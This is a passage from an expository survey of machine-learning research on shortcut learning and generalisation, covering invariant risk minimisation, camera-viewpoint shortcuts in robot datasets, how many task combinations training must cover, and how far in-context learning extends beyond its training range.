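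Suppose two spurious features each have a noise variance of 1. The table gives their averages when y is +1, and the averages change sign when y is −1. The best classifier's weight on a quantity with average m and variance v is 2m/v. The sum of the two features has a variance of 2, so its best weight equals its average.

| Environment | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Best weight on the sum |
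|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −4 | −4 |

If the training data come from A and B, each feature alone is more informative in one environment than in the other, so IRM rules out using either alone. But their sum is equally informative in A and B, and the same weight is best in both, so IRM allows a predictor to use the sum. Such a predictor even scores better under IRM than one that follows the rule, because the additional information reduces the training error, but in environment D the sum predicts the wrong label.

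Adding environment C solves the problem. Suppose the predictor uses w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second. This sum has the same average in A and B only if 3w₁ + w₂ = w₁ + 3w₂, so w₁ must equal w₂. For the average to be the same in C as well, 2w₁ must equal 4w₁, so both weights must be zero. Each new environment adds one equation, and eliminating two features takes two equations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with d spurious features and linear predictors, IRM finds the rule when there are more than d environments, apart from special cases. With d or fewer environments whose averages are linearly independent, a predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower error than the rule. They assume an unlimited number of examples from each environment, so more data from the same hospitals would not help.

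The number of environments needed can be impractically large, because photographs or scans may have far more misleading features than there are environments available. The number also depends on the model's assumptions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives cases where the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) fails even with infinitely many environments.

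With nonlinear predictors, the number of training environments is no longer enough to tell whether a shortcut has been removed. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct another patched shortcut, a predictor that follows the rule close to the training environments and uses the spurious features everywhere else. In high dimensions, it differs from the rule on so little of the training data that detecting the difference would take exponentially many examples. The predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time in a new environment that is far enough from the training environments and reverses the spurious correlations.

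Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the IRM objective, but not that training would find it. The only sure protection they identify is to have training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, but in that case ordinary training should work about as well as IRM.

### A million robot episodes in separate fragments

Large robotics datasets come from many environments, but each laboratory tends to film its own tasks from its own camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three robot models in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel". All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The models' training data, Open X-Embodiment, included the spoon task in one sub-dataset and the Coke task in another. The models had apparently associated the scene's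 appearance with the second sub-dataset and ignored the instruction.

Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million episodes, so a shortage of data is not the obvious explanation for shortcut learning. Xing and colleagues compared 27 of its sub-datasets with common collections of images and captions. The robot sub-datasets were much less varied internally. Even one designed to be diverse was less varied by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also had very little visual overlap with each other.

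To see why this creates a shortcut, let u be the task and v the camera viewpoint, and suppose that the two are independent within each sub-dataset. In the combined data they may still be related, because the viewpoint can reveal which sub-dataset an episode comes from, and this reveals something about the task. Xing and colleagues measure the relation by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint says nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no task or viewpoint in common, it is

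4/(C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the sub-datasets, measured as the sum of their entropies in bits. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is 0.33.

| Contents of each of the two sub-datasets | Shared by both | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | nothing | 1 |
| 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | nothing | 0.33 |
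| 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | 2 tasks, 2 viewpoints | 0.10 |
| 4 tasks, 4 viewpoints | everything | 0 |

Variety within the sub-datasets makes the shortcut less useful. In the first row, the model can ignore the instruction. In the second row, the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, but this only narrows eight tasks to four, and the model needs the instruction to choose among them. More episodes of the same kind would not change any of these values.

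Overlap between sub-datasets directly weakens the relation between task and viewpoint. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on this relation that falls as the sub-datasets share more tasks and viewpoints. However, their measure of overlap counts a shared viewpoint in full even if one of the sub-datasets hardly uses it. Suppose two sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but one uses the first task and the first viewpoint 99% of the time, while the other uses the second task and the second viewpoint 99% of the time. The bound would be zero, although the viewpoint would still predict the task very well. Adding a few episodes from another laboratory's camera position is therefore not enough to make task and viewpoint independent.

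Xing and colleagues also reproduced the failure on a real robot. They fine-tuned the model π₀ on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They suggest that models rely on the camera image more than on the text because the sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, and models learn the larger differences first.

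They advise people who collect robot data to vary the tasks and the irrelevant conditions independently within each sub-dataset, and to make the sub-datasets overlap in the factors that matter most. They also artificially altered existing datasets to increase variety and reduce the differences between sub-datasets. With carefully chosen alterations, π₀ relied less on shortcuts, both in simulation and on a real robot.

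### When a more reliable shortcut helps

All these results suggest that examples contradicting a shortcut make the rule easier to learn, at least if they are varied. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Their models read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to classify the sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead. For 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, the sum is 33, which is odd, but the largest number is 14, so the shortcut gives "even".

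Chou and Hoang used training sets of 16,384 examples and varied the share on which the shortcut was right. They tested the models only on examples where the shortcut was wrong, and counted how many of 30 runs with different random seeds reached 100% accuracy at any point in training.

| Share of training examples on which the shortcut is right | Examples that contradict it | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two heads |
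|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 8,190 | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | about 4,920 | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | about 1,640 | 0% | 77% |

When fewer examples contradicted the shortcut, the smaller model learned the general rule less often, as expected, but the larger model learned it more often. Results were similar for two-layer models when the shortcut was the parity of the first number instead of the parity of the largest number.

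Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. A model first learns the shortcut and soon gets the consistent examples right with high confidence. The loss and gradients from these examples then fall almost to zero, so they barely change the model's weights. The exceptions still have a high loss, so they dominate further training and can push a sufficiently capable model towards the rule. The two-layer models went through these stages. At 90%, they first attended to the largest number, and the successful runs later spread their attention over the others.

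The size of the gradients is weaker evidence than it seems. In the one-layer, one-head models trained with 90% of examples consistent with the shortcut, the average gradient on the exceptions was about nine times as large as on the consistent examples, yet none of these models learned the rule. A model trained on this mix will show that ratio once it stops changing, because the total gradients of the two groups must then cancel out and there are nine times as many consistent examples. The two-layer models reached a ratio of about 17, but this could be either a cause or a result of learning the rule. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

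Another explanation is that the shortcut was a useful first step. To use it, a model has to learn which numbers are odd and which are even, which it also needs to know to find the parity of the sum. When attention to the largest number peaked, the two-layer models trained at 90% were already good at telling odd numbers from even ones, but those trained at 50% were poor at it.

A variant of the task with remainders after division by 3 also fits this explanation. The shortcut was the remainder of the first number, which matches that of the sum a third of the time by chance. When the training data had this share of matches, no two-layer model learned the rule. Among models with two layers and two heads, 93% learned it when the share was 15%, and 90% did when the share was 50%. Under this explanation, any departure from chance, in either direction, makes it useful for the model to learn about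 remainders. Chou and Hoang interpret the same pattern as saturation, and the results are consistent with both accounts. In CoinRun, by contrast, learning to move right teaches an agent nothing about what a coin looks like.

The findings contradict the earlier results less directly than they appear to. At 50%, the largest number does not help predict the answer, so there is no shortcut to remove. The two-layer models failed there for some other reason, perhaps because they memorised the examples. Even at 90%, about 1,640 varied examples contradicted the shortcut, more than in the opening calculation and similar to the number of random levels in CoinRun. Chou and Hoang did not go above 90%, so their results do not show how rare the exceptions can become before the benefit disappears.

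Strong correlation among the features that cause the label can also help. In the simplified transformer that Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) study in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, this correlation leads training to filter out spurious features. The effect does not depend on making the shortcut more reliable.

The benefit that Chou and Hoang found also varies with the task and the model. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head models always learned the rule, even at 50%. In the version that combined remainders after division by 3 with the largest number, a one-layer model succeeded in half its runs, more than any two-layer model. Models could also lose the rule after learning it. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs at 90% reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the shortcut.

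A common remedy for shortcuts is to discard majority examples until the shortcut is no better than chance. In most of these tasks, two-layer models did worst at that balance. But Chou and Hoang kept the size of the training set fixed and did not test any rebalancing method, so their results do not show how a model would do if a developer added more exceptions to an existing dataset.

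## Which combinations must training include for the rest to follow?

The robot models that picked up a Coke can instead of a spoon had trained on data that lacked many combinations of task and camera viewpoint. Training data for any large problem has such gaps, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If a robot has to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible tasks. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000. Developers therefore need compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that the model saw separately in training. In recent experiments, models sometimes achieved this after training on a quarter of the combinations and sometimes failed even after training on three quarters.

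### Every part at least once

The weakest requirement is that every part appears somewhere in training. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, call this compositional support. A training distribution P has it with respect to a test distribution Q if, for every factor k,

supp P(z<sub>k</sub>) = supp Q(z<sub>k</sub>)

Here z<sub>k</sub> is the value of factor k (which object, for instance), and supp is the set of values with non-zero probability. If training never includes the fourth button, a task with that button tests how the model handles an unfamiliar value, not how it recombines familiar ones.

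Compositional support is easy to achieve but guarantees little. If the objects, containers and buttons are each numbered from 0 to 3, the tasks (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3) include each object, container and button once. But the three numbers always match, so a policy can solve these tasks using only the object's number. Such a policy fails on all 60 remaining tasks.

Even a model with the right structure can fail if the training data do not tie the parts together. Suppose there are two factors with four values each, and the model correctly assumes that the output is a sum, f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). If it trains only on (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), it can add 5 to u(1) and subtract 5 from v(1) without changing any training output, but its answer for (1, 0) changes by 5. Seven combinations remove this freedom, namely the four with b = 0 and the three others with a = 0.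 Every other output then follows from

f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0)

If each of the 16 combinations instead has its own arbitrary answer, the model must see all 16.

### Conditions that guarantee the rest

Wiedemer and colleagues extended this reasoning to outputs that are harder to take apart than a sum. Their images contain two simple shapes, called sprites, and the front one can hide part of the other. They assume that the process behind the images has the form

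f(z) = C(φ<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>), …, φ<sub>K</sub>(z<sub>K</sub>))

where φ<sub>k</sub> draws component k on its own and the composition function C puts the drawings together. They prove that a model which matches f exactly on the training distribution also matches it on every other combination of the same parts, if several conditions hold besides compositional support. The model must use the same C as the true process, and the functions must be smooth. The model's components must agree with the true ones at one training point, which rules out offsets like the 5 that moved between u and v. In practice, the models generalised without any information about such a point.

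The last condition, sufficient support, concerns the training data. Each part must appear alongside enough different partners to reveal it fully. For the sprites, this means that every pixel of the rear sprite is visible in at least one training image. Formally, for each value of component k there must be a finite set of training points p with that value for which the matrix

Σ<sub>p</sub> ∂C/∂φ<sub>k</sub>

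has full rank. A pixel that is always hidden adds nothing to this sum, so the training data do not determine what the model should draw there.

Wiedemer and colleagues compared a model of this form with a single network of about the same size. In the main training set, one sprite varied while the other kept a base appearance, so most pairs of sprites were missing. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a model that always outputs the average image.

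| Training images | Model | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One sprite varies at a time | Single network | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies at a time | Separate components | 0.951 |
| One sprite varies at a time, some values missing | Separate components | 0.895 |
| The two sprites are always very similar | Separate components | 0.589 |

The first two models trained on the same kind of images and both scored about 0.95 on familiar combinations, so coverage that is enough for one model can be useless for another. In the third row, the errors occurred exactly at the missing values. In the fourth, parts of the rear sprite were always hidden. But the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, since a model that overlaid the sprites using transparency reached 0.979 on all combinations even though it could not meet the rank condition.

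Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteed compositional generalization. The model's steps must match the true steps of the task, which Li calls structural alignment. Each intermediate result must also be unambiguous and minimised, meaning it keeps every distinction that later steps need and no others.

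Li's smallest example has three binary inputs, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model combines the first two inputs into an intermediate value, then combines that value with the third input.

| Cases | Inputs and correct output |
|---|---|
| Four training cases | 000 → 0, 010 → 1, 101 → 0, 111 → 1 |
| Two further training cases | 001 → 1, 011 → 0 |
| Test cases | 100 → 1, 110 → 0 |

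With all six training cases, this model got both test cases right in each of 25 runs. A fully connected network without the two steps got both wrong every time.

The test cases are the only ones in which the first input is 1 and the third is 0, so training never includes that pair of values. The model does not need to see this pair because the first input matters only through the intermediate value. If the first step gives the same result for 10 as for 01, the test case 100 and the training case 010 are identical at the second step. The intermediate value therefore has to leave out distinctions that the task does not need. Li added noise and a penalty on large internal values to make the network do this, and it failed without them.

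It also failed when Li removed the training cases 001 and 011, even though training still included every input that either step would receive in testing. In the four remaining cases, the first and third inputs are always equal, so they cancel out and the right answer is the second input. Without the two disambiguating examples that Li removed, copying the second input fits every training case but gives the wrong answer on both test cases.

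Li verified the proof with Lean 4, a program for checking mathematics. The necessity half of the proof relies largely on the assumption that a model cannot provably generalise unless training, or some equivalent constraint, covers every input that its steps will receive in testing. The condition is therefore necessary only for guaranteed generalisation, and a model that lacks the guarantee may still generalise. Developers also have to know the true steps of the task, which Li accepts is difficult outside controlled settings.

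### Sixteen tasks that contain every pair

A developer who does not know a task's structure can aim to cover every pair of values. For the robot with four objects, four containers and four buttons, one way is to demonstrate each object a and container b with button a + b mod 4, the remainder when a + b is divided by 4. The table shows which button goes with each object and container.

| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
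|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each button appears once in every row and once in every column, so any two of the three values determine the third. Each of the 3 × 16 = 48 pairs of values therefore occurs in exactly one of the 16 tasks. The set omits the task (1, 2, 0), for example, but includes all its pairs: object 1 with container 2 in (1, 2, 3), object 1 with button 0 in (1, 3, 0), and container 2 with button 0 in (2, 2, 0). No smaller set covers all 48 pairs, because each of the 16 pairs of object and container needs its own task.

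In simulation, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, tested a set of 16 tasks with this property. They kept the total number of demonstrations the same across training sets of different sizes. A policy trained on the 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48, while one trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were limited, the 16-task set did better than the full set, which spread the same number of demonstrations over four times as many tasks, but this advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

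Familiar pairs also helped in less regular training sets. Across 55 sets of training tasks, Wang and colleagues counted how many of the three pairs in each held-out task had appeared in training. Among sets of the same size, policies generally succeeded more often on tasks with more familiar pairs, mainly when there were 12 training tasks or fewer. Performance on the training tasks did not predict how well a policy would generalise, as three of their policies show.

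| Training tasks | Loss on training tasks | Loss on other tasks | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

Pairwise coverage does not rule out every shortcut. In any set that contains each pair exactly once, the object and the container together determine the button. A policy could ignore the button instruction, work out the button from the other two, and make no mistakes in training. It would press the wrong button in all 48 other tasks. Wang and colleagues' policy evidently did not learn this shortcut, presumably because reading one instruction is much simpler than calculating it from two others. A model with a different prior might have learned it.

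Training does not always need to cover every pair, either. In a simpler setup with only an object and a container, success levelled off after training on about 8 of the 16 tasks, even though every held-out task was an unseen pair.

Wang and colleagues link their results to an upper bound on how much the loss rises from training to test tasks. The bound includes terms for unfamiliar parts, unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar combinations. The combination term measures how far apart the training and test distributions of the other instructions are with one instruction held fixed, on a scale from 0 to 2. If all 64 tasks are equally likely in testing, it is 1.875 for the four tasks with matching numbers and 1.5 for the 16-task set. This drop is small compared with the rise in success from under 1% to 78%. The bound is too loose to explain why pairs are enough, so the case for pairwise coverage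 depends on the experiments.

After training on the four matching tasks, the policy had a success rate of 0.4% on the other 60. This rose to 54.7% after brief fine-tuning on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Policies trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy could already grasp, place and press, but had not learned which instruction should control which action. Because the fine-tuning included demonstrations of the 60 tasks, the 54.7% measures how fast the policy adapted, not how well it generalised to unseen tasks.

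Some pairs matter more than others. In a harder task, the robot had to place two objects in different containers, but the instructions named only the second object's container, so the robot had to avoid that container when placing the first object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and reduced the number of distinct pairs of first object and forbidden container from 12 to 4. With fewer pairs in training, the robot used the forbidden container more often in new tasks and succeeded less often. A policy that received only the instruction for its current step did well on the original task after training on few combinations. In the harder task, it could not learn to avoid the forbidden container from any training set, because its input when placing the first object didn't include the instruction that named the container.

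A small test with human demonstrations is less informative because the policy rarely succeeded at any task. It was trained on 9 of 27 tasks and succeeded in 11.7% of attempts at those and 13.0% of attempts at the other 18, which were new combinations.

### More combinations or more examples of each

When the number of training examples is fixed, adding combinations leaves fewer examples of each. Developers face this tradeoff in instruction tuning, but image generation allows a cleaner comparison. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, on drawings of simple shapes. Each drawing had labels for properties such as shape, colour and position.

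Four shapes and eight colours make 32 combinations. Sethi and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied how many of the 32 combinations these included. At each dataset size, models trained on more combinations did better on the unseen ones, even though they had fewer images of each. Adding images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. The models trained on 24 combinations (75%) generated the right shape in the right colour for every unseen combination.

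Other pairs of properties needed more coverage or less. For each pair, the table gives accuracy on unseen combinations for the property the models got wrong more often. All the models were almost perfect on the combinations in their training sets.

| Properties | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour and shape | 93% | 96% | 100% |
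| Position and size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Position and shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Colour and count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Size and shape | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and count | 13% | 14% | 10% |

For size and shape, a likely reason is that the two properties are not independent. A triangle and a circle with the same radius setting cover different areas, so a model cannot learn what a size setting looks like from one shape and apply it unchanged to another. Two thirds of the size errors at 75% coverage were triangles of one size that the models drew about 8% too large. For shape and count, 79% of the images contained objects that touched and merged into a single blob. The blob matched no shape, and the scoring program had to split it before counting. More coverage did not fix this, and the low scores may partly reflect how the program measured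 the images.

A wider range of one property can also help a model recognise another. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 75,000 images of cubes, cylinders and spheres, with partial descriptions for it to complete. Some pairings of a colour with a cube or cylinder were missing from the training images. With eight colours, the model almost never named the right shape for a cube or cylinder in a colour it had not seen on that shape, apparently because it had learned to infer shape from colour. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

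Adding more images with the same eight colours slightly lowered accuracy on unseen combinations. Increasing the number of colours to 216 raised it by up to 89 percentage points. Even when trained on only a quarter of the images, a model with 216 colours did far better than the eight-colour model trained on all of them.

This fits the earlier finding that diversity weakens a shortcut that needs a separate association for each case. A model that infers shape from colour has to learn which shapes go with each colour, while the features that distinguish a cube from a cylinder stay the same. Limited capacity is a poor explanation, because del Río and colleagues found that smaller models did worse on unseen combinations with eight colours, and larger models did better with 216.

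They also tested two ways to make colour less useful without adding colours. Randomly changing the hues in each training image raised accuracy on shape by up to 15 points. Limiting each image to three colours raised it by up to 14.8 points, but lowered accuracy at naming colours by up to 14.3 points. A developer who makes one property harder to rely on may therefore make the model worse at identifying that property.

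Del Río and colleagues then varied how many colours cubes and cylinders shared while keeping the total number of colours fixed. They measured the relation between colour and shape using normalised mutual information, as Xing and colleagues did for task and viewpoint. Models did better on unseen combinations when this relation was weaker, with a correlation of −0.79. But when the relation was about equally strong, models trained on more colours still did better. Both the number of colours and how many of them the shapes share seem to matter.

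### New sequences that are not new functions

A correct answer on an unseen combination is weaker evidence of a general rule than it seems if the combination is equivalent to something the model has already learned. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues examined this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), using small transformers that apply a sequence of functions to a six-letter string, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Their "direct" models trained only on final outputs, while their step-by-step models also trained on the output of each function along the way.

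Different sequences can have the same overall effect. Sorting the letters of "banana" and then taking the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does taking the most frequent letter first and then sorting. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent. When one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a direct model can get the test sequence right by treating it as another name for the training sequence.

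To remove these equivalences, they used six functions that each replace letters according to a random one-to-one table, so every sequence has a different overall effect. They trained models on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. The direct models scored 0% at every length from two to six, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

Pruthi and colleagues then added a function that leaves the string unchanged and used it to pad every sequence to a length of seven. The direct models did almost perfectly on these sequences. Two real functions in a given order can be placed among seven positions in 21 ways, so a random 80% of the sequences will almost certainly include some of these placements. To get the others right, a model only has to learn that the padding has no effect.

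They also varied the overlap directly, using more ordinary functions such as sorting and taking the most frequent letter. The direct models scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did. Splitting the data this way can also change how often each function appears at each position, which may account for part of the difference. The 0% on random letter tables is cleaner evidence because those splits were random.

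The same experiment shows that a benchmark can easily overstate generalisation. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95%, they missed many partial equivalences, and direct models scored 84% on test sets with supposedly no overlap. Many benchmarks count a sequence as new if that exact sequence is absent from training, but Pruthi and colleagues argue that it should count as new only if its overall effect is new.

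Step-by-step models do not need equivalent sequences, but they do depend on what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage. This is how well training matches testing in where each function appears and which functions are next to each other. For positions, they measure the mismatch by

D<sub>pos</sub> = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> q<sub>i</sub>(t) ln(q<sub>i</sub>(t)/p<sub>i</sub>(t))

where k is the length of the sequences, and p<sub>i</sub>(t) and q<sub>i</sub>(t) are the shares of training and test sequences with function t at position i. Suppose two functions fill the first position in 90% and 10% of training sequences, and these shares are reversed in testing. The inner sum for that position is then 0.1 ln(1/9) + 0.9 ln 9, or 1.76. It is zero if the shares are equal, and infinite if testing puts a function where training never did.

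As D<sub>pos</sub> increased, accuracy fell for both kinds of model. For these models, a function in first place and the same function in fourth place are to some extent different parts, so training has to cover both rather than just include each function somewhere. Among step-by-step models, those that encoded relative positions were less sensitive to the mismatch than those that encoded absolute positions.

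Pruthi and colleagues looked for the effect of equivalence in the pretrained language model Llama 3 8B. They used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that includes several implementations of the same programming problem, and fine-tuned the model to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the test problems, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. Real programs also differ in length and structure, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

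### Why the required share differs

The robot needed to train on a quarter of its tasks, whereas the diffusion models still made many errors on size and shape after training on three quarters of the combinations. These shares are not directly comparable, because every held-out task for the robot was a new triple made of familiar pairs. The diffusion models had only two properties to combine, so every unseen combination was an unseen pair.

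With four values per factor, 16 tasks can cover every pair of values for up to five factors, though designs with four or five factors need a different construction from a + b mod 4. The share of possible tasks needed to cover every pair thus falls quickly as factors are added.

| Factors with four values each | Possible tasks | Tasks needed to cover every pair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
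| 3 | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |

Covering pairs may not be enough for longer tasks. Wang and colleagues expect that some would need training to cover triples or larger groups, which would still take far fewer tasks than the full set.

The share can be misleading even when the number of factors stays the same. Sethi and colleagues repeated the colour-and-shape experiment with more colours and shapes, using about 15,000 images each time.

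| Shapes | Colours | Share of combinations in training | Average combinations per shape | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 38% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 6 | 100% |

Across all twelve versions, the models were perfect whenever each shape appeared in at least six combinations on average. But the total number of combinations predicted accuracy almost as well as the number per shape, and several versions, including the third row, had only one training run. Both counts predicted accuracy better than the share of combinations did. The results also help to explain why the colour and shape models in the earlier table did so well at "25%", because their training set actually contained 11 of the 32 combinations, while the models in the first row here had only 8.

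The rest of the difference comes from how the parts interact and how the model handles them. A model can learn colour once and apply it to any shape, but the effect of a size setting depends on the shape. The container the robot used for the first object depended on a later instruction, so training had to cover that specific pair. For a sum of two four-valued factors, 7 of the 16 combinations were enough, but only for a model that already treated the output as a sum. After training on 80% of the sequences of random letter tables, the direct transformers got none of the rest right, while the step-by-step models got nearly all of them right.

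## How far outside its training range does a learned rule hold?

A developer can list the robot's 64 tasks and see exactly which ones are missing from the training set. But many tasks vary continuously. A road can curve by any amount, for example, so no dataset contains every possible curve. The training data cover a range of cases, and the developer needs to know what the model will do outside that range.

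Linear regression, where each task is a vector w, gives a simple example of such a region. If every vector has length 1, each task is a point on the surface of a sphere. Suppose the training tasks all lie in a cap, within a certain angle of the north pole, and the test tasks come from the rest of the sphere.

### Training on a cap of the sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ran this experiment with transformers in 10 dimensions. Each prompt contained 50 examples of one task, and each training prompt used a new task from the cap. They trained 12 models on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180°. The half-angle is measured from the pole to the edge of the cap, so a 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it.

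Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre.

A 120° cap covers most of a sphere's surface, especially in high dimensions, where the surface is concentrated near the equator.

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 3 dimensions | Share in 10 dimensions |
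|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

The missing 6% still includes tasks far from the training data, since a task at 175° from the pole is 55° from the nearest training task. The share of the sphere covered also doesn't seem to determine where the change happens, because in 3 dimensions it still came at about 120°, even though the cap then leaves out a quarter of the surface.

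A predictor restricted to tasks in the cap can at best answer with the vector in the cap nearest to the true task. For a 120° cap and a task at 175°, its average squared error is 2 − 2 cos 55°, or 0.85, little better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The transformer's error was close to zero. As in the earlier regression experiments, it did better on new tasks because it had not learned the best predictor for its training data. Models trained on caps of 45° or more already beat the restricted predictor on distant tasks, though they were far from solving them.

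Specialising also helped on tasks inside the cap. When the prompt was short, models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares on these tasks, because training had already narrowed down roughly where w could be. Models trained on caps of 120° or more performed much like least squares.

To see how cap size and the number of tasks interact, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on fixed sets of 4 to 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, the models failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they solved new tasks inside it but not outside. They solved tasks across the whole sphere only when both the cap and the number of tasks were large enough. The minimum cap size for success on distant tasks depended on the number of tasks, and vice versa.

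The critical angle was the same for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers, whereas the threshold in the number of tasks can depend on the model's size and rises with the dimension. But the angle rose from 120° to about 135° when the outputs were noisy or the task was classification. When the tasks were small nonlinear networks, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the networks' weights. They have no theory that predicts these angles.

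### Two lines that span a plane

Suppose each task consists of three numbers, and every training task has the form (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0). The output is then a multiple of either the first input or the second. Each kind of task forms a line, and the two lines span a plane containing every task of the form (a, b, 0). The task (1, 1, 0) lies in this plane but has zero probability density in training because no training task uses both inputs.

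Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved that a simple model trained on such lines can solve every task in the plane. Their theorem also covers larger subspaces, and any number of them. It makes several assumptions:

- The model is a single layer of linear attention with the best possible weights for its training distribution.
- The inputs follow a normal distribution, which stays the same in testing.
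- The training tasks come equally often from normal distributions on subspaces at right angles to one another.
- Prompts are unlimited in length, both in training and in testing.

The model's error is then σ², the noise variance, which no predictor can avoid.

The reason is that the fixed matrix by which linear attention multiplies its estimate of w treats each direction separately. If the training tasks have variance λ in some direction, the best matrix multiplies that component of the estimate by

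g = λ / ((1 + 1/n)λ + (V + σ²)/n)

where n is the number of examples in a training prompt and V is the variance of the tasks summed over all directions. As n grows, g approaches 1 in any direction that the training tasks use. The matrix has no way to express that these tasks never use two directions at once, so the model handles (1, 1, 0) as easily as (1, 0, 0).

In a direction that no training task uses, λ and g are both zero. Given the task (1, 0, 1), the model drops the third component and predicts the first input alone, so its average squared error is 1. More generally, if the training tasks span q dimensions and the test tasks tilt out of that span by an angle θ, the error is

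q sin²θ + σ²

The average squared length of the test tasks is q, so the model loses a share sin²θ of the signal. At θ = 30° it loses a quarter, and at 90° it does no better than always predicting zero.

This failure depends on the training tasks having no component at all outside the span. If λ is 0.01 in the third direction, V is about 2 and there is no noise, the best model keeps 43% of that component after training on prompts of 150 examples and 98% with prompts of 10,000. A small amount of variation in every direction can therefore be enough for linear attention if the training prompts are long.

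Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer transformer trained on two 5-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, and also with nonlinear functions. Transformers trained on multiples of three cosine curves, one curve at a time, could fit mixtures of all three, but those trained on only one curve could not. The researchers conclude that in-context learning appears to extend beyond its training data only when the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks.

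A transformer can fail on a new task even when that task lies within the span of its training tasks. In the cap experiment, even the tasks in a 15° cap varied in all ten directions and so spanned the whole space, but the model trained on them failed outside the cap. Unlike linear attention, a transformer can learn where the edge of the cap is, which lowers its training loss. A more capable model may therefore extend a rule less far than a simpler one.

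### When broader training makes results worse

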